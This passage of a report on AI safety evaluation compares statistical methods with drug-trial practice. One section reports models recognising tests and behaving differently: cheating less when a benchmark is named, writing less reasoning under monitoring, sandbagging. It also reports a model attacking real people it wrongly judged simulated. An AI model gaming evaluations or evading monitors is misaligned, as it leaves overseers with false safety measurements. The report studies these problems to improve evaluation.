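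The evaluator can measure some biases without expert grades by varying the irrelevant feature herself. She can swap the order of two answers to see whether the judge prefers whichever comes first. She can also write the same content in a terse and an elaborate version, so that any difference in the verdicts must come from the style. Xu and colleagues found that they could estimate c from the verdicts on these paired versions. But the evaluator has to suspect a bias before she can test for it, and she has to be able to change the feature without changing the answer's safety. She therefore can't use this method to test whether the judge misses dangers that she doesn't know about herself.

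The alternative is to collect a few trusted labels, which Xu and colleagues used to decide whether to apply the correction for each judge and task. With ten or more trusted labels, their rule never wrongly applied it in 6,000 decisions, though they put the upper limit on its error rate at 6%.

### What random expert grades repair

Experts can distinguish World A from World B by grading a small number of transcripts. In World B, about 3% of the transcripts the judge passed are unsafe. If experts grade 100 passed transcripts chosen at random, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one unsafe transcript. In World A they would find none. At GDPval's $86 a review, this check would cost $8,600.

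To estimate the rate itself, the developer can have experts grade 1,000 transcripts drawn at random from all 20,000 and apply the correction from prediction-powered inference. In World B, the experts will find about 40 unsafe transcripts, of which the judge will have flagged about ten, and the corrected estimate will be right on average. The correction works for every form of circularity that affects only the judge, because the random sample contains the unsafe transcripts the judge missed in proportion to how often they occur. The judge may have missed them because it comes from the same family as the system, because all models have the same gap in their knowledge, or because the system learned to evade it.

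When experts grade a random sample, circularity makes the judge less useful but doesn't bias the result. In World A, where the judge's verdicts match the experts' exactly, the judge could in theory reduce the number of expert grades needed by about 95%. In World B, it could reduce that number by about 23%. Without expert grades, the same circularity would produce an error of three percentage points that the developer couldn't detect or estimate.

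The developer needs a fresh sample for each system, because a judge's error depends on what it is judging. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of judge and model against true answers. The experts also have to work independently. If they see the judge's verdict before they give their own, or read an AI-written summary instead of the transcript, their grades may have the same errors the sample is supposed to reveal. If the system hides something so well that the experts miss it too, their grades can't correct the judge's error.

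### Errors passed from one judge to the next

When developers replace their judges as models improve, they can avoid paying experts again by checking the new judge against the old one's verdicts. If they do this repeatedly, each judge may agree closely with the one before it while the verdicts gradually become less accurate.

Suppose experts find that the first judge catches 90% of unsafe answers. The second judge catches 90% of what the first would catch and nothing else, so it catches 81% of unsafe answers, but a check against the first judge's verdicts would put its catch rate at 90%. The table continues this pattern for a system whose true unsafe rate is 4%, assuming the judges raise no false alarms.

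| Judge | Catch rate against the previous judge | True catch rate | Unsafe rate it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% (against experts) | 90% | 3.6% |
| Second | 90% | 81% | 3.2% |
| Third | 90% | 73% | 2.9% |
| Fifth | 90% | 59% | 2.4% |
| Tenth | 90% | 35% | 1.4% |

By the tenth judge, the developer would report about a third of the true rate, and no check would have detected the problem. If each new judge added an error of half a percentage point in a random direction, the errors would partly cancel, and the typical total after ten judges would be about 1.6 percentage points, compared with five if the errors all went the same way. Judges that share training data and blind spots are more likely to err in the same direction.

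A new judge could also catch some problems that the old one missed. But a check against the old judge's verdicts would count these correct detections as false alarms, and a developer who tuned the new judge to reduce false alarms would train it to miss those problems too.

This decline isn't inevitable, because a capable model can learn from a weaker one's labels without copying all its mistakes. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on weaker models' labels, using 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets. The strong model gained more on tasks where the two models initially differed more. But if capable models' mistakes keep converging, a new judge will bring fewer strengths that the old one lacked. Having experts grade a random sample for each new judge would allow its error to be measured against the truth rather than against its predecessor.

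### Systems that recognise a test

Expert grades show how a system behaved in the transcripts the experts read. If the transcripts come from a test, and the system behaves differently when it recognises a test, even perfect grades will give the wrong rate for ordinary use. Suppose a system gives unsafe answers 4% of the time in ordinary use but only 1% of the time in tests. Experts who graded all 20,000 test transcripts correctly would still report an unsafe rate of 1%.

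The strongest models now commonly recognise when they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. It also reports that OpenAI found its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they were told that a monitor was watching. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within months.

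A model that considers whether it is in a test won't necessarily change its behaviour. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases where it did, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the results. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the readings linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic did not report whether those choices made the model look safer, or by how much.

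One small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting way to cheat, with and without an opening line that described it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative because it comes from one task and a couple of days' work. But if Fable 5.2 reacted the same way to tests it recognised unaided, an evaluator would measure about a fifth of its true cheating rate.

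The evidence doesn't support assuming that tests always make systems look safer and raising every risk estimate to compensate. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved its performance considerably, and giving it a false purpose worsened its performance considerably. A model may do badly in a test because it has wrongly guessed what the evaluator wants.

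A model may also behave worse because it thinks its situation isn't real. During a UK AISI security test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They therefore advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model appears to believe it is in a simulation.

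The direction of the error may also depend on the kind of test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes how a model might deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous capabilities, and act more honest and cooperative than usual on a test of how it tends to behave. Both would make it look safer than it is. A predictor trained on such results would learn the system's test behaviour and predict more of it.

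Evaluators can try to make tests harder to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes test runs that none of the models in the study could reliably tell apart from real deployment data. The study dates from April 2026, before the release of Mythos 5.2, so newer models might be able to tell the difference. A surer method is to have experts grade a random sample of transcripts from real use. This measures the behaviour that matters, but only after release, when unsafe answers can already do harm. A developer could measure how the previous version's behaviour differed between tests and real use, then adjust the new version's test results by that difference. But Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 reacted so differently to the same sentence that the adjustment might be badly wrong.

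## What drug regulators accept when predictions adjust a randomised trial

A predictor that shares blind spots with the evaluated system does much less harm when its predictions only adjust a comparison between randomised arms. Drug companies want to use predictions this way to run trials with fewer patients, and regulators in Europe and the United States allow it under certain conditions.

The method drug regulators have examined most closely is prognostic covariate adjustment, which the company Unlearn.AI developed and trademarked as PROCOVA. A covariate is a fact about a participant that analysts take into account, such as age. PROCOVA's covariate is a prognostic score, a model's prediction of how the participant would do on placebo. Unlearn calls these predictions digital twins. They come from models trained on patient records, not from language models.

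### The three steps

*Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022) is a formal ruling by the European Medicines Agency, the European Union's drug regulator, on whether companies may use the method in their trials. It describes the method in three steps.

1. Train a model on past patients who received placebo or standard care, and check how well its predictions match their outcomes.
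2. Use the expected correlation between scores and outcomes to calculate how many participants the new trial needs.
3. After the trial, estimate the treatment's effect with a regression that includes each participant's score.

The regression in the third step is

outcome = a + τ × treatment + b × score + noise

where treatment is 1 for people who received it and 0 for the control arm. The effect of the treatment is τ, and b is how much the outcome changes with each extra point of prognostic score. The regression estimates b from the new trial's own results, so a predictor that exaggerates differences between people gets less weight. Statisticians have used this kind of regression, called analysis of covariance or ANCOVA, since the 1930s.

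Suppose the uplift trial with 200 novices marks each person's work out of 100. The AI arm averages 50 and the control arm 42, a difference of 8. By chance, slightly abler novices have ended up in the AI arm, where the prognostic scores average 41, compared with 39 in the control arm. If each extra point of score goes with half a mark, then

adjusted uplift = difference in marks − b × difference in scores = 8 − 0.5 × 2 = 7

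### Why a poor score does little harm

The scores use only facts recorded before the trial, and chance alone decides who gets the AI system. The difference in average scores between the arms would therefore average zero over many repetitions of the trial, so subtracting a multiple of it leaves the estimate right on average. If the predictor scores everyone 20 points too high, the average scores become 61 and 59, but the difference is still 2 and the adjusted uplift is still 7. If the scores are pure noise, b will be close to zero and the adjustment will change almost nothing. In a trial of 200 people, such scores raise the variance by only about 0.5%.

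If the evaluator replaced the control arm with the over-optimistic scores, she would compare the AI arm's 50 marks with a predicted 61 and conclude that AI makes novices much worse.

Unlearn tested the method in simulated trials of 500 patients, repeating each kind of trial 10,000 times. The table gives the average squared error of the estimated effect.

| Simulated trial | No adjustment | Score from a trained model | Perfect score |
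|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes follow a straight line | 3.49 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Outcomes follow a curve | 7.73 | 1.85 | 0.82 |
| Effect differs between patients | 5.54 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| Model trained on a different population | 7.65 | 6.79 | 0.82 |

In the last row, a perfect score would have reduced the error by 89%, but the trained model reduced it by only 11%. The mismatch between populations removed most of the possible gain but did not bias the estimate.

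This protection depends on two conditions. The first is that the score must use nothing the treatment could have affected. The laboratory trial's late baseline surveys would not meet this condition. If access to AI had raised participants' confidence before they answered, adjusting for a score that used confidence would remove part of the effect the trial was meant to measure.

The other condition is that analysts fix the score before they see any results. In the European Medicines Agency's *Submission of comments on Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™) with responses* (2022), the drug company MSD warned that a company could build several models and keep whichever gave the best result. The agency replied that the company must specify the score in advance. MSD also pointed out that someone could tamper with a model in a way outsiders cannot detect. The agency treated that as outside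 its ruling, but random assignment also limits this damage. Tampering can make the scores useless, but it cannot bias them towards one arm if they are final before assignment.

A model trained on control patients may predict outcomes better in the control arm than in the treated arm. If the arms also differ in size, the usual standard errors can be too small, and the trial will then produce too many type I errors. As a remedy, the agency accepts robust standard errors, which allow for different amounts of noise in the two arms.

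### What the European opinion accepts and declines

In mid-stage and late-stage randomised trials, the agency accepts PROCOVA for the primary analysis, which decides whether the trial has succeeded. The outcome must be continuous, such as a memory test score, rather than a yes-or-no result or the time until an event. The method's guarantees hold for sufficiently large samples. For smaller trials, the agency recommends using the t-distribution to calculate more cautious confidence intervals.

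Companies may also use the expected gain in precision to recruit fewer people, if their sample-size calculation allows for uncertainty about how well the score will work. The agency doesn't rank PROCOVA above other forms of adjustment. After a society of biostatisticians complained that the draft read "like marketing", the agency agreed to add a statement that it was not singling out any method as the best.

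The opinion does not approve any method for building the predictor. The agency wrote that it "cannot qualify a formalised procedure for prognostic model development", because Unlearn had explored only specific settings and nobody could foresee whether prediction would work in other settings. It also declined to say how precise such models are in general. MSD had objected that two companies could build different models from identical data and reach different conclusions about the same trial. The agency answered that this is true of any model-based analysis.

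The ruling also does not cover regressions in which the treatment's effect varies with the score. The standard regression estimates the average effect across the whole trial and may give biased results for particular groups of patients. Unlearn instructs analysts who want to study one group to fit a separate regression to that group.

### What the agency asks for

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) mainly wants to prevent companies from recruiting too few people because they overestimate how well the predictor works. Unlearn wrote a handbook for trial statisticians in answer to the agency's questions, and the company's *Response to EMA Qualification Advice List of Issues Dated 2 December 2021* (2021) reproduces the handbook's main instructions.

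Statisticians have to measure the correlation on patients whose data did not train the model. These patients should also meet the new trial's main entry criteria, such as age and stage of disease. If no such data exist, the handbook advises against using PROCOVA. If the correlation in these patients' data is less than 90% of that in the training data, the model has probably learned quirks of its training set, and the statisticians should plan more cautiously.

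They do this by multiplying the correlation by a deflation factor, a number below 1, before they calculate the sample size. The handbook suggests a factor of about 0.95 if the model did well on two or more independent datasets and about 0.90 if it did well on one. It recommends repeating the calculation with the factor lowered by about 0.05 if standard care has changed, if important facts about patients will often be missing, or if the score may predict outcomes less well in treated patients. According to the European Medicines Agency, Unlearn originally used 0.9 in its example without a clear rationale. The agency warns that no single factor covers every source of uncertainty.

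A company also has to show that PROCOVA beats ordinary adjustment for a few facts such as age or a test score at the start. The handbook gives the extra saving in participants as

1 − (1 − B²) / (1 − A²)

where A is the correlation of the ordinary covariates with the outcome and B is the deflated correlation of the prognostic score. If a simple reasoning test has a correlation of 0.4 and the score has 0.45, the score saves only 5% more participants than the test. MSD doubted that there would usually be any extra gain, since late-stage trials already adjust for the strongest known factors. The agency expects an advantage only if the model captures a curved relation that ordinary adjustment would miss.

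Finally, the trial must be large enough to reveal side effects, and sometimes to give precise results for more than one outcome or for important groups of patients. A score that predicts the main outcome well does not help to find unexpected side effects.

### The American position

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued general guidance on covariate adjustment in 2023. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery and Development*, the FDA recommends adjusting for covariates that predict the outcome and allows prognostic scores if the company locks them before anyone learns who received which treatment. The guidance is broader than the European opinion because it covers non-linear as well as linear regressions. Analysts often use non-linear regressions for yes-or-no outcomes.

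The FDA's views on PROCOVA itself come from the website of its developer, Unlearn, where Fisher (2024) reproduced five FDA comments in *US FDA comments on Unlearn's PROCOVA methodology*. The FDA agreed that PROCOVA is a special case of ANCOVA, and that adjusting for the score is valid if it comes from independent external data and the company specifies it in advance. Fisher presented the comments as agreement with the European regulator, but the FDA also wrote that PROCOVA "may or may not" give a more precise result than ordinary adjustment.

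The FDA was more cautious about smaller trials. It warned that the score's correlation with the outcome might differ in the new trial, and said it is usually good practice to calculate the sample size as if there were no adjustment. The agency also declined to admit PROCOVA to its pilot programme for new methods because existing guidance covered it, and Fisher treats this as confirmation that the method is acceptable. Neither regulator has said that Unlearn's predictions are accurate.

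Regulators have since written more about AI, but they have not extended the approval. *Digital Twins for Clinical Development* (Yang, 2026) identifies the 2022 opinion and the 2023 guidance as the documents that directly support prognostic scores. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI and the 2026 principles it issued with the European agency do not endorse any particular use of digital twins.

### Gains in real trials

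Unlearn's main demonstration for the European agency was a reanalysis of a finished trial of DHA, an omega-3 fatty acid, in 402 people with Alzheimer's disease. Unlearn built two models from the records of 6,919 people with the disease, keeping some records out of training to measure the models' accuracy. The held-out records included 345 people who resembled the trial's participants and had complete results. Among them, the two models' scores had correlations of 0.36 and 0.43 with the change in a test of memory and thinking. After multiplying these correlations by a deflation factor of 0.9, Unlearn calculated that the trial would have needed 361 people with the first model or 343 with the second, which is 10% or 15% fewer.

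The smaller trials gave intervals of almost the same width as the original for the outcome Unlearn had planned around. For a second outcome, a rating of dementia severity, the intervals were about 6% wider. The agency found the results supportive but noted that Unlearn had excluded patients who dropped out, which would not be acceptable in a real submission.

The AWARE trial gave similar results. It randomly assigned 453 people with early Alzheimer's disease to placebo or one of three doses of the drug tilavonemab. *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (Yang, Gamalo and Fu, 2026) reports that a model trained on 6,736 earlier patients reduced the unexplained variance in the 96-week outcomes by 9% to 15%, which would allow a trial smaller by the same percentage. *Assessment of AI‐generated digital twin (DT) methodology on reduction of treatment effect* (Wang, Florian and colleagues, 2025) is a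 conference abstract by staff of Unlearn and AbbVie, the company that ran the trial. It reports correlations of 0.360 and 0.305 for two outcomes and a more cautious saving of 5% to 10%.

Yang and colleagues classify the AWARE result as exploratory because the analysts applied the method after the trial had finished. The same analysis could serve as primary evidence if a company planned it in advance. The abstract and the DHA reanalysis compare PROCOVA with no adjustment, so the gain over ordinary adjustment would probably be smaller. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care* notes that an independent method based on finding similar past patients reduced the number of participants needed by about as much as Unlearn's models did. A company may therefore get most of the benefit without a sophisticated model.

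Reductions look larger when they are quoted for the control arm alone. Unlearn told NeurologyLive that its digital twins could reduce the control arm by up to 33% in trials it had reanalysed with Johnson & Johnson. In a trial with two equal arms, a score that reduces the variance by 20% lets a company cut either both arms by 20% or the control arm alone by a third. Cutting only the control arm reduces total enrolment by less, about 17%, but fewer patients receive a placebo.

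Gains can also shrink because the score predicts outcomes less well in the treated arm. When *Prediction-powered Inference for Clinical Trials* applied models of disease progression to trial data, the correlation for one cognitive test was 0.625 in controls but only 0.125 in treated patients. If the arms are equal in size and their outcomes vary equally, the saving is roughly the square of the average of the two correlations. Here that is 14%, compared with 39% if the correlation in controls held in both arms.

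### Participants saved in an uplift trial

As with expert grades, adjustment reduces the number of participants needed by a fraction approximately equal to the squared correlation. Suppose an unadjusted uplift trial needs 200 novices to have an 80% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would worry the evaluator. The table shows how many novices she would need for the same chance with scores of different quality. The last column shows her chance of detecting that uplift if she recruits that number but the correlation turns out to be only 0.2, about what language models achieved when they imitated individual survey participants.

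| Correlation used in planning | Participants saved | Participants needed | Chance of detection if the true correlation is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 192 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 150 | 70% |
| 0.5, deflated by 0.9 to 0.45 | 20% | 160 | 72% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 102 | 53% |

The deflation factor compensates for a slightly optimistic estimate but offers little protection when the predictor fails to transfer to the new trial. An evaluator who planned for a correlation of 0.7 and got 0.2 would miss a worrying uplift almost half the time.

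The correlation may also be lower in the AI arm than in data collected without AI. If AI lets weak novices catch up with strong ones, their background will matter less to the result. With a correlation of 0.5 in the control arm and 0.1 in the AI arm, the average is 0.3 and the saving falls from 25% to 9%.

The savings are probably not achievable when few people succeed. Suppose a tenth of novices have a 30% chance of completing the task without AI and the rest have a 4% chance, so that 6.6% succeed overall, as in the laboratory trial. Even a predictor that knew every novice's exact chance would have a correlation of only about 0.31 with who succeeds, because most of the variation is luck. It would reduce the number of participants needed by about 10%, and a real predictor would reduce it by less.

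### Which requirements carry over to AI evaluation

Most of the rules about the score apply directly to uplift trials. An evaluator should use only facts recorded before any participant has access to AI, test the predictor on people who were not in its training data, and compare it with a simple formula. If the predictor is a language model, the safest way to lock it is to calculate and store every novice's score before random assignment, because the developer of a hosted model may change it during the trial. Using a predictor related to the AI system under test does not bias the result, because its errors can't systematically favour either arm.

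The outcomes still have to be real measurements. If an AI judge marks the novices' work and prefers text that an AI system helped to write, the trial will overstate the uplift. Adjusting for prognostic scores will not correct this.

The requirement that a trial be large enough for its other purposes also applies to AI safety evaluation. An evaluator may need to know whether AI helps people with some biology training more than complete beginners, or whether a few participants find a dangerous shortcut. A smaller trial makes both harder to detect, even if it estimates the average uplift precisely.

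The restriction to continuous outcomes is harder to meet, because the most important outcome in an uplift trial is often whether people complete the task. The adjustment is still algebraically valid for a difference between two success rates, but the usual large-sample intervals are unreliable when an arm has only five successes. A graded outcome, such as the number of steps completed correctly, would fit the European opinion better and give a predictor more variation to predict. But it could misrepresent the uplift that matters if AI helps with many easy steps and not with the one that stops most novices.

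Evaluators also lack the historical data that the method needs. Unlearn chose Alzheimer's disease because researchers had run more than 150 randomised trials since the 1990s, and standard treatments and outcome measures had changed little in 17 years. Uplift trials are few, and the free tools available to a control arm can change within months. The handbook treats a major change in standard care as a rare event that requires an extra calculation, but AI evaluators should expect a similar change in the control arm's tools in every trial.

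A trial that is too small can miss a real effect, and the consequences of this also differ between drug trials and uplift trials. A drug whose benefit is missed usually fails to win approval, and the company bears much of the loss. If an uplift trial misses a real effect, a dangerous system may look safe. Controlling type I errors does not prevent this, because it only limits false alarms, in which a trial finds uplift that does not exist.

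The FDA's advice to plan the sample without counting on the adjustment therefore makes even more sense for AI safety than for drugs. If the evaluator keeps all 200 novices and the score has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcomes, her chance of detecting the worrying uplift rises from 80% to about 90%. If the score doesn't predict the outcomes, her chance is still almost 80%.

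## What drug regulators require before outside data replace a control arm

A bad prognostic score does little harm in a randomised trial because the trial still has real controls. A company that gives the new drug to every participant loses that protection and needs comparison data from outside the trial. Regulators sometimes allow this. Yang and colleagues cite a review of selected disease areas that found 45 FDA approvals relying on external controls between 2000 and 2019, 80% of them for rare diseases.

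### How to build a control group from outside data

An external control usually consists of real patients from earlier trials, registries or health records. Analysts often choose or weight them using a propensity score, the estimated probability that a person with given characteristics would be in the new trial rather than the outside data. They match each treated patient with outside patients who have similar scores, or give more weight to outside patients who most resemble the treated ones.

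Replacing a control arm with matched outside patients assumes that, once the recorded characteristics match, the outside patients' average outcome equals what the treated patients' average would have been without the drug. Matching can correct for a difference in age if both sources recorded age, but not for a difference in something nobody recorded, and no one can detect such a difference from the data.

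Economists use the term "synthetic control" for a more specific method. To estimate the effect of a tobacco-control programme that California adopted in 1988, Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010) built an imaginary California without the programme. It was about 33% Utah, 23% Nevada, 20% Montana, 16% Colorado and 7% Connecticut. Its cigarette sales in any year are

predicted sales = w₁ × sales in state 1 + w₂ × sales in state 2 + …

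where the weights w can't be negative and must add up to 1. The researchers chose weights that made the combination track California's real sales before the programme began. If California had differed from the combination in some important unmeasured way, the two would probably have drifted apart during those years. The method still assumes that they would have stayed together afterwards, and that nothing else affected only one of them. Patients in a drug trial seldom have such a long record of the outcome before treatment, so a "synthetic control arm" in medicine usually means weighted or modelled patients.

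A model can also generate the whole control group. In a 2026 study reviewed by Yang and colleagues, Kakularam and colleagues tried this on SORAML, a finished trial of sorafenib for leukaemia. They trained a model on 1,377 patients from earlier trials and a registry, set aside the trial's real placebo arm, and matched generated patients to the 134 people who had received sorafenib. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly patients in the two groups relapse, die or otherwise fail treatment, was 0.66 with the generated controls and 0.64 with the real ones.

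That is close agreement, but nobody could have checked it without the real placebo arm. Yang and colleagues add that the interval around the 0.66 leaves out the model's uncertainty, and they class the result as exploratory. The generated patients add no information about untreated people beyond the 1,377 records, so generating thousands more would narrow the interval without improving the estimate.

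### The rules and their status

The International Council for Harmonisation, where regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, adopted its E10 guideline on control groups in 2000. E10 limits external controls to cases where the drug's effect is dramatic and the usual course of the disease is highly predictable. The outcome should also be objective, and researchers should know how patients' characteristics and other treatments affect it. Depression would be a poor candidate for external controls because it often improves without treatment and patients rate their own symptoms.

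The US FDA's *Considerations for the Design and Conduct of Externally Controlled Trials* (2023), a non-binding draft, covers trials in which outside patients replace the control arm entirely. Another FDA draft, from January 2026, covers Bayesian methods, which combine new data with earlier information. According to HLC's *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, companies could use these methods for a trial's primary analysis if they justify how they use the earlier data and show that it won't bias the result.

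European rules on external controls are less developed. EMA's *Reflection paper on establishing efficacy based on single-arm trials* (2024) is final and covers trials that have no control arm and that companies submit as their main evidence. EMA's *Concept Paper on the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026) only recommends writing a separate document on external controls, and a drafting group is planned for the second quarter of 2026.

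### What a company has to show

In its draft guidance, the FDA asks companies to choose the control group and the analysis before the trial starts. A company that waited for the treated patients' results could try several databases and keep the one that made its drug look best. Companies should therefore list every data source they looked at and explain why they used or rejected each one. The FDA also recommends an audit trail of who looked at the data and what analyses they ran.

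The outside patients should resemble the treated ones in age, severity of disease, other illnesses and earlier treatment. They should also have received similar care, but this is hard to establish because ordinary medical records often omit other drugs and procedures. Data from an earlier period can mislead even when patients have the same disease. Doctors used to diagnose some inherited disorders from symptoms but now find them earlier with genetic tests. Patients in the older data will therefore have died sooner after diagnosis than patients in a new trial, even if the drug does nothing.

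Both groups also need the same starting point. Suppose 100 patients enter each group on the day their previous treatment fails, and ten in each group die within a month, before the treated group starts the new drug. If the company counts only the treated patients who started the drug, it leaves out ten deaths from that group but keeps ten in the control group, so the drug will appear to have prevented ten deaths. An uplift trial would have the same problem if its AI arm included only novices who finished a training week, while the outside controls included everyone who enrolled.

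Outcomes are comparable only if researchers measure them in the same way, ideally without knowing who received the drug. Trial doctors scan tumours on a fixed schedule, but ordinary clinics scan them irregularly, which changes when a cancer appears to have grown. Strokes and heart attacks are easier to compare because they are objective and need immediate care, which makes medical records more likely to include them.

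The RCT-DUPLICATE project, described by Yang and colleagues, gives some idea of how much these details matter. Its researchers used insurance claims to try to reproduce the results of 32 randomised trials, following plans registered in advance. The correlation between the claims-based and trial results was 0.93 for the 16 trials whose design the claims data could closely reproduce, and 0.53 for the other 16. The researchers divided the trials this way after seeing the results, so the contrast may be exaggerated.

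The FDA's draft guidance covers only individual patient records. With only a published average, analysts couldn't apply the new trial's entry criteria to the outside group or match patients one by one, and the regulator couldn't repeat the analysis.

A company that meets these requirements still can't rule out bias, so the FDA expects external controls to be more convincing when the drug's effect is large. Cancer trials often measure tumour shrinkage without a control arm because tumours rarely shrink without treatment. The agency considers external controls unsuitable when the course of a disease is poorly understood or varies a lot between patients. It also advises against using them to show that a drug is no worse than an existing treatment.

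### Accepted and refused

The FDA accepted an external control when it approved cerliponase alfa in 2017 for CLN2 disease, a rare inherited brain disorder in which children lose the ability to walk and talk. The company compared 22 treated children with 42 untreated children from earlier records. Over 96 weeks, half of the untreated children had a lasting loss of two grades on a scale of walking ability, or lost the ability to walk completely. Only one of the 22 treated children did. If each treated child had faced the same 50% risk, the probability of one decline or none would have been about one in 180,000. Chance was not a plausible explanation, and bias could have explained the result only if the groups had differed enormously.

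Omburtamab, a treatment for neuroblastoma that has spread to the brain and spinal cord, failed the same kind of test in 2022. Its developer compared the survival of treated children with that of children in a German registry. The FDA's reviewers could not attribute the longer survival to the drug because they found that the two groups had received different care. All 16 outside advisers voted that the company had not shown that the drug improved survival, and the FDA declined to approve it.

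The FDA has changed its position twice on AMT-130, a gene therapy for Huntington's disease, which gradually destroys movement and thinking. Surgeons deliver the therapy into the brain. Its developer, uniQure (2026), says the American study randomly assigned 16 patients to the therapy and ten to a sham procedure. Four of the ten later switched to the therapy. For longer-term results, the company compared treated patients with matched people in Enroll-HD, a database of people with the disease who are followed over time. In September 2025, uniQure reported that the high dose had slowed the disease by 75% over three years.

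According to BioSpace's *FDA reversals in rare disease space highlight confusion around external controls*, the FDA agreed in 2024 that uniQure could use a comparison with patients in an outside database as the main evidence for approval of AMT-130, its gene therapy for Huntington's disease. The FDA withdrew its agreement in November 2025 and asked for a new trial with sham surgery. Manufacturing Chemist's *FDA rejects uniQure Huntington's gene therapy AMT-130, demands randomised trial* (2026) reports a senior official's objections, although uniQure had not yet filed an application. People who have just had brain surgery may expect to get better, which can affect their symptoms, while people in a database have no such expectation. The external comparison showed a benefit after one year, but the comparison with the sham group did not.

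Only a real control arm could have revealed that conflict. But with only ten sham patients, the randomised comparison could easily have missed a real benefit. uniQure also argued that sham surgery would expose patients to hours of anaesthesia with no benefit to them. The official replied that the sham procedure would take about 30 minutes and involve no drilling.

In June 2026 the FDA agreed to consider an application for AMT-130 based mainly on three-year results from 12 high-dose patients. *UniQure to file gene therapy for approval, reflecting major shifts at FDA* (Bell, 2026) describes this as a reversal after two senior officials left the agency. *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD* (HDBuzz) reports that the FDA has accepted the application for review.

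After applying, the company released new results, which depended heavily on the choice of control group. The table gives uniQure's (2026) figures for high-dose patients. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the drug did nothing, and researchers conventionally call values below 0.05 statistically significant.

| Comparison | Slowing on the main scale | Slowing on daily functioning |
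|---|---|---|
| 3 years, 15 patients, updated database | 80% (p = 0.005) | 67% (p = 0.011) |
| 4 years, 12 patients, updated database | 44% (p = 0.144) | 61% (p = 0.008) |
| 4 years, 12 patients, older database | 54% (p = 0.041) | 68% (p = 0.001) |

The last two rows concern the same treated patients, but the main result is significant only with the older database. uniQure argues that the updated database makes the drug look worse than it is. By four years, 53% of the matched controls' data were missing, and the people who had dropped out had been declining faster. The argument is plausible, because the controls lost 1.39 points on the main scale over three years but only about 0.2 more in the fourth. But the company ran the analysis with the older database after seeing the results, and the FDA asks companies to choose their controls beforehand to prevent this.

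The FDA has recently refused other external controls. In July 2025 it turned down deramiocel, a cell therapy for heart disease caused by Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The developer, Capricor, had run an extension study in which everyone received the drug, and compared those patients with records of untreated patients. Capricor's chief executive told BioSpace that this comparison was one of the FDA's major objections. Capricor reapplied with a successful later trial, and the FDA was due to decide by August 22, 2026. In November 2025 the agency turned down troriluzole, a drug for a rare movement disorder, even though a three-year study with external controls had met its goals. The FDA's reasons included unmeasured differences between the groups and the lack of a plan fixed in advance.

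Two decisions on Hunter syndrome, a rare inherited disease, suggest that whether a trial needs its own control arm depends heavily on the outcome measured. The FDA rejected REGENXBIO's gene therapy partly because the external controls were not comparable with the trial's patients. In March 2026 it approved Denali's enzyme treatment based on a trial without a placebo group, in which a disease marker in the spinal fluid fell by 91%. Differences between patients are unlikely to explain such a large fall.

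A regulator may still reject an external control that it agreed to beforehand. Harpreet Singh, a former FDA division director, told BioSpace that the agency can advise on an external control but can't make a final judgment until it has reviewed the whole application. A company that skips the control arm may therefore have to run a randomised trial years later.

### Adding outside patients to a smaller control arm

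A company can compromise by recruiting some controls and adding outside patients to them. Comparing the two groups then shows whether their outcomes are similar. Van der Laan and colleagues tried adding patients from insurance claims to DEVOTE, a trial of two kinds of insulin in 7,637 people, as Yang and colleagues describe. Pooling everyone reversed the direction of the trial's two-year result. A method that estimates and removes the outside data's bias did better. At 18 months, the estimated difference in serious heart problems and strokes was −0.70 percentage points from the trial alone (interval −1.89 to 0.48) and −0.65 with the outside patients (interval −1.29 to −0.001). The interval with the outside patients just excluded zero at 18 months, but not at two years.

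Such a gain usually has a drawback. Suppose an uplift trial has 100 novices in each arm and scores their work out of 100, and the scores have a standard deviation of 20. The evaluator uses a test that should report an uplift only 2.5% of the time when there is none. To improve precision, she adds 100 people from an earlier trial to her control arm.

| Control group | Wrongly reports an uplift | Detects a real uplift of 8 marks |
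|---|---|---|
| The trial's own 100 controls | 2.5% | 81% |
| Plus 100 outsiders who perform the same | 2.5% | 90% |
| Plus 100 outsiders who score 5 marks lower | 17% | 99% |
| Plus 100 outsiders who score 5 marks higher | 0.1% | 61% |

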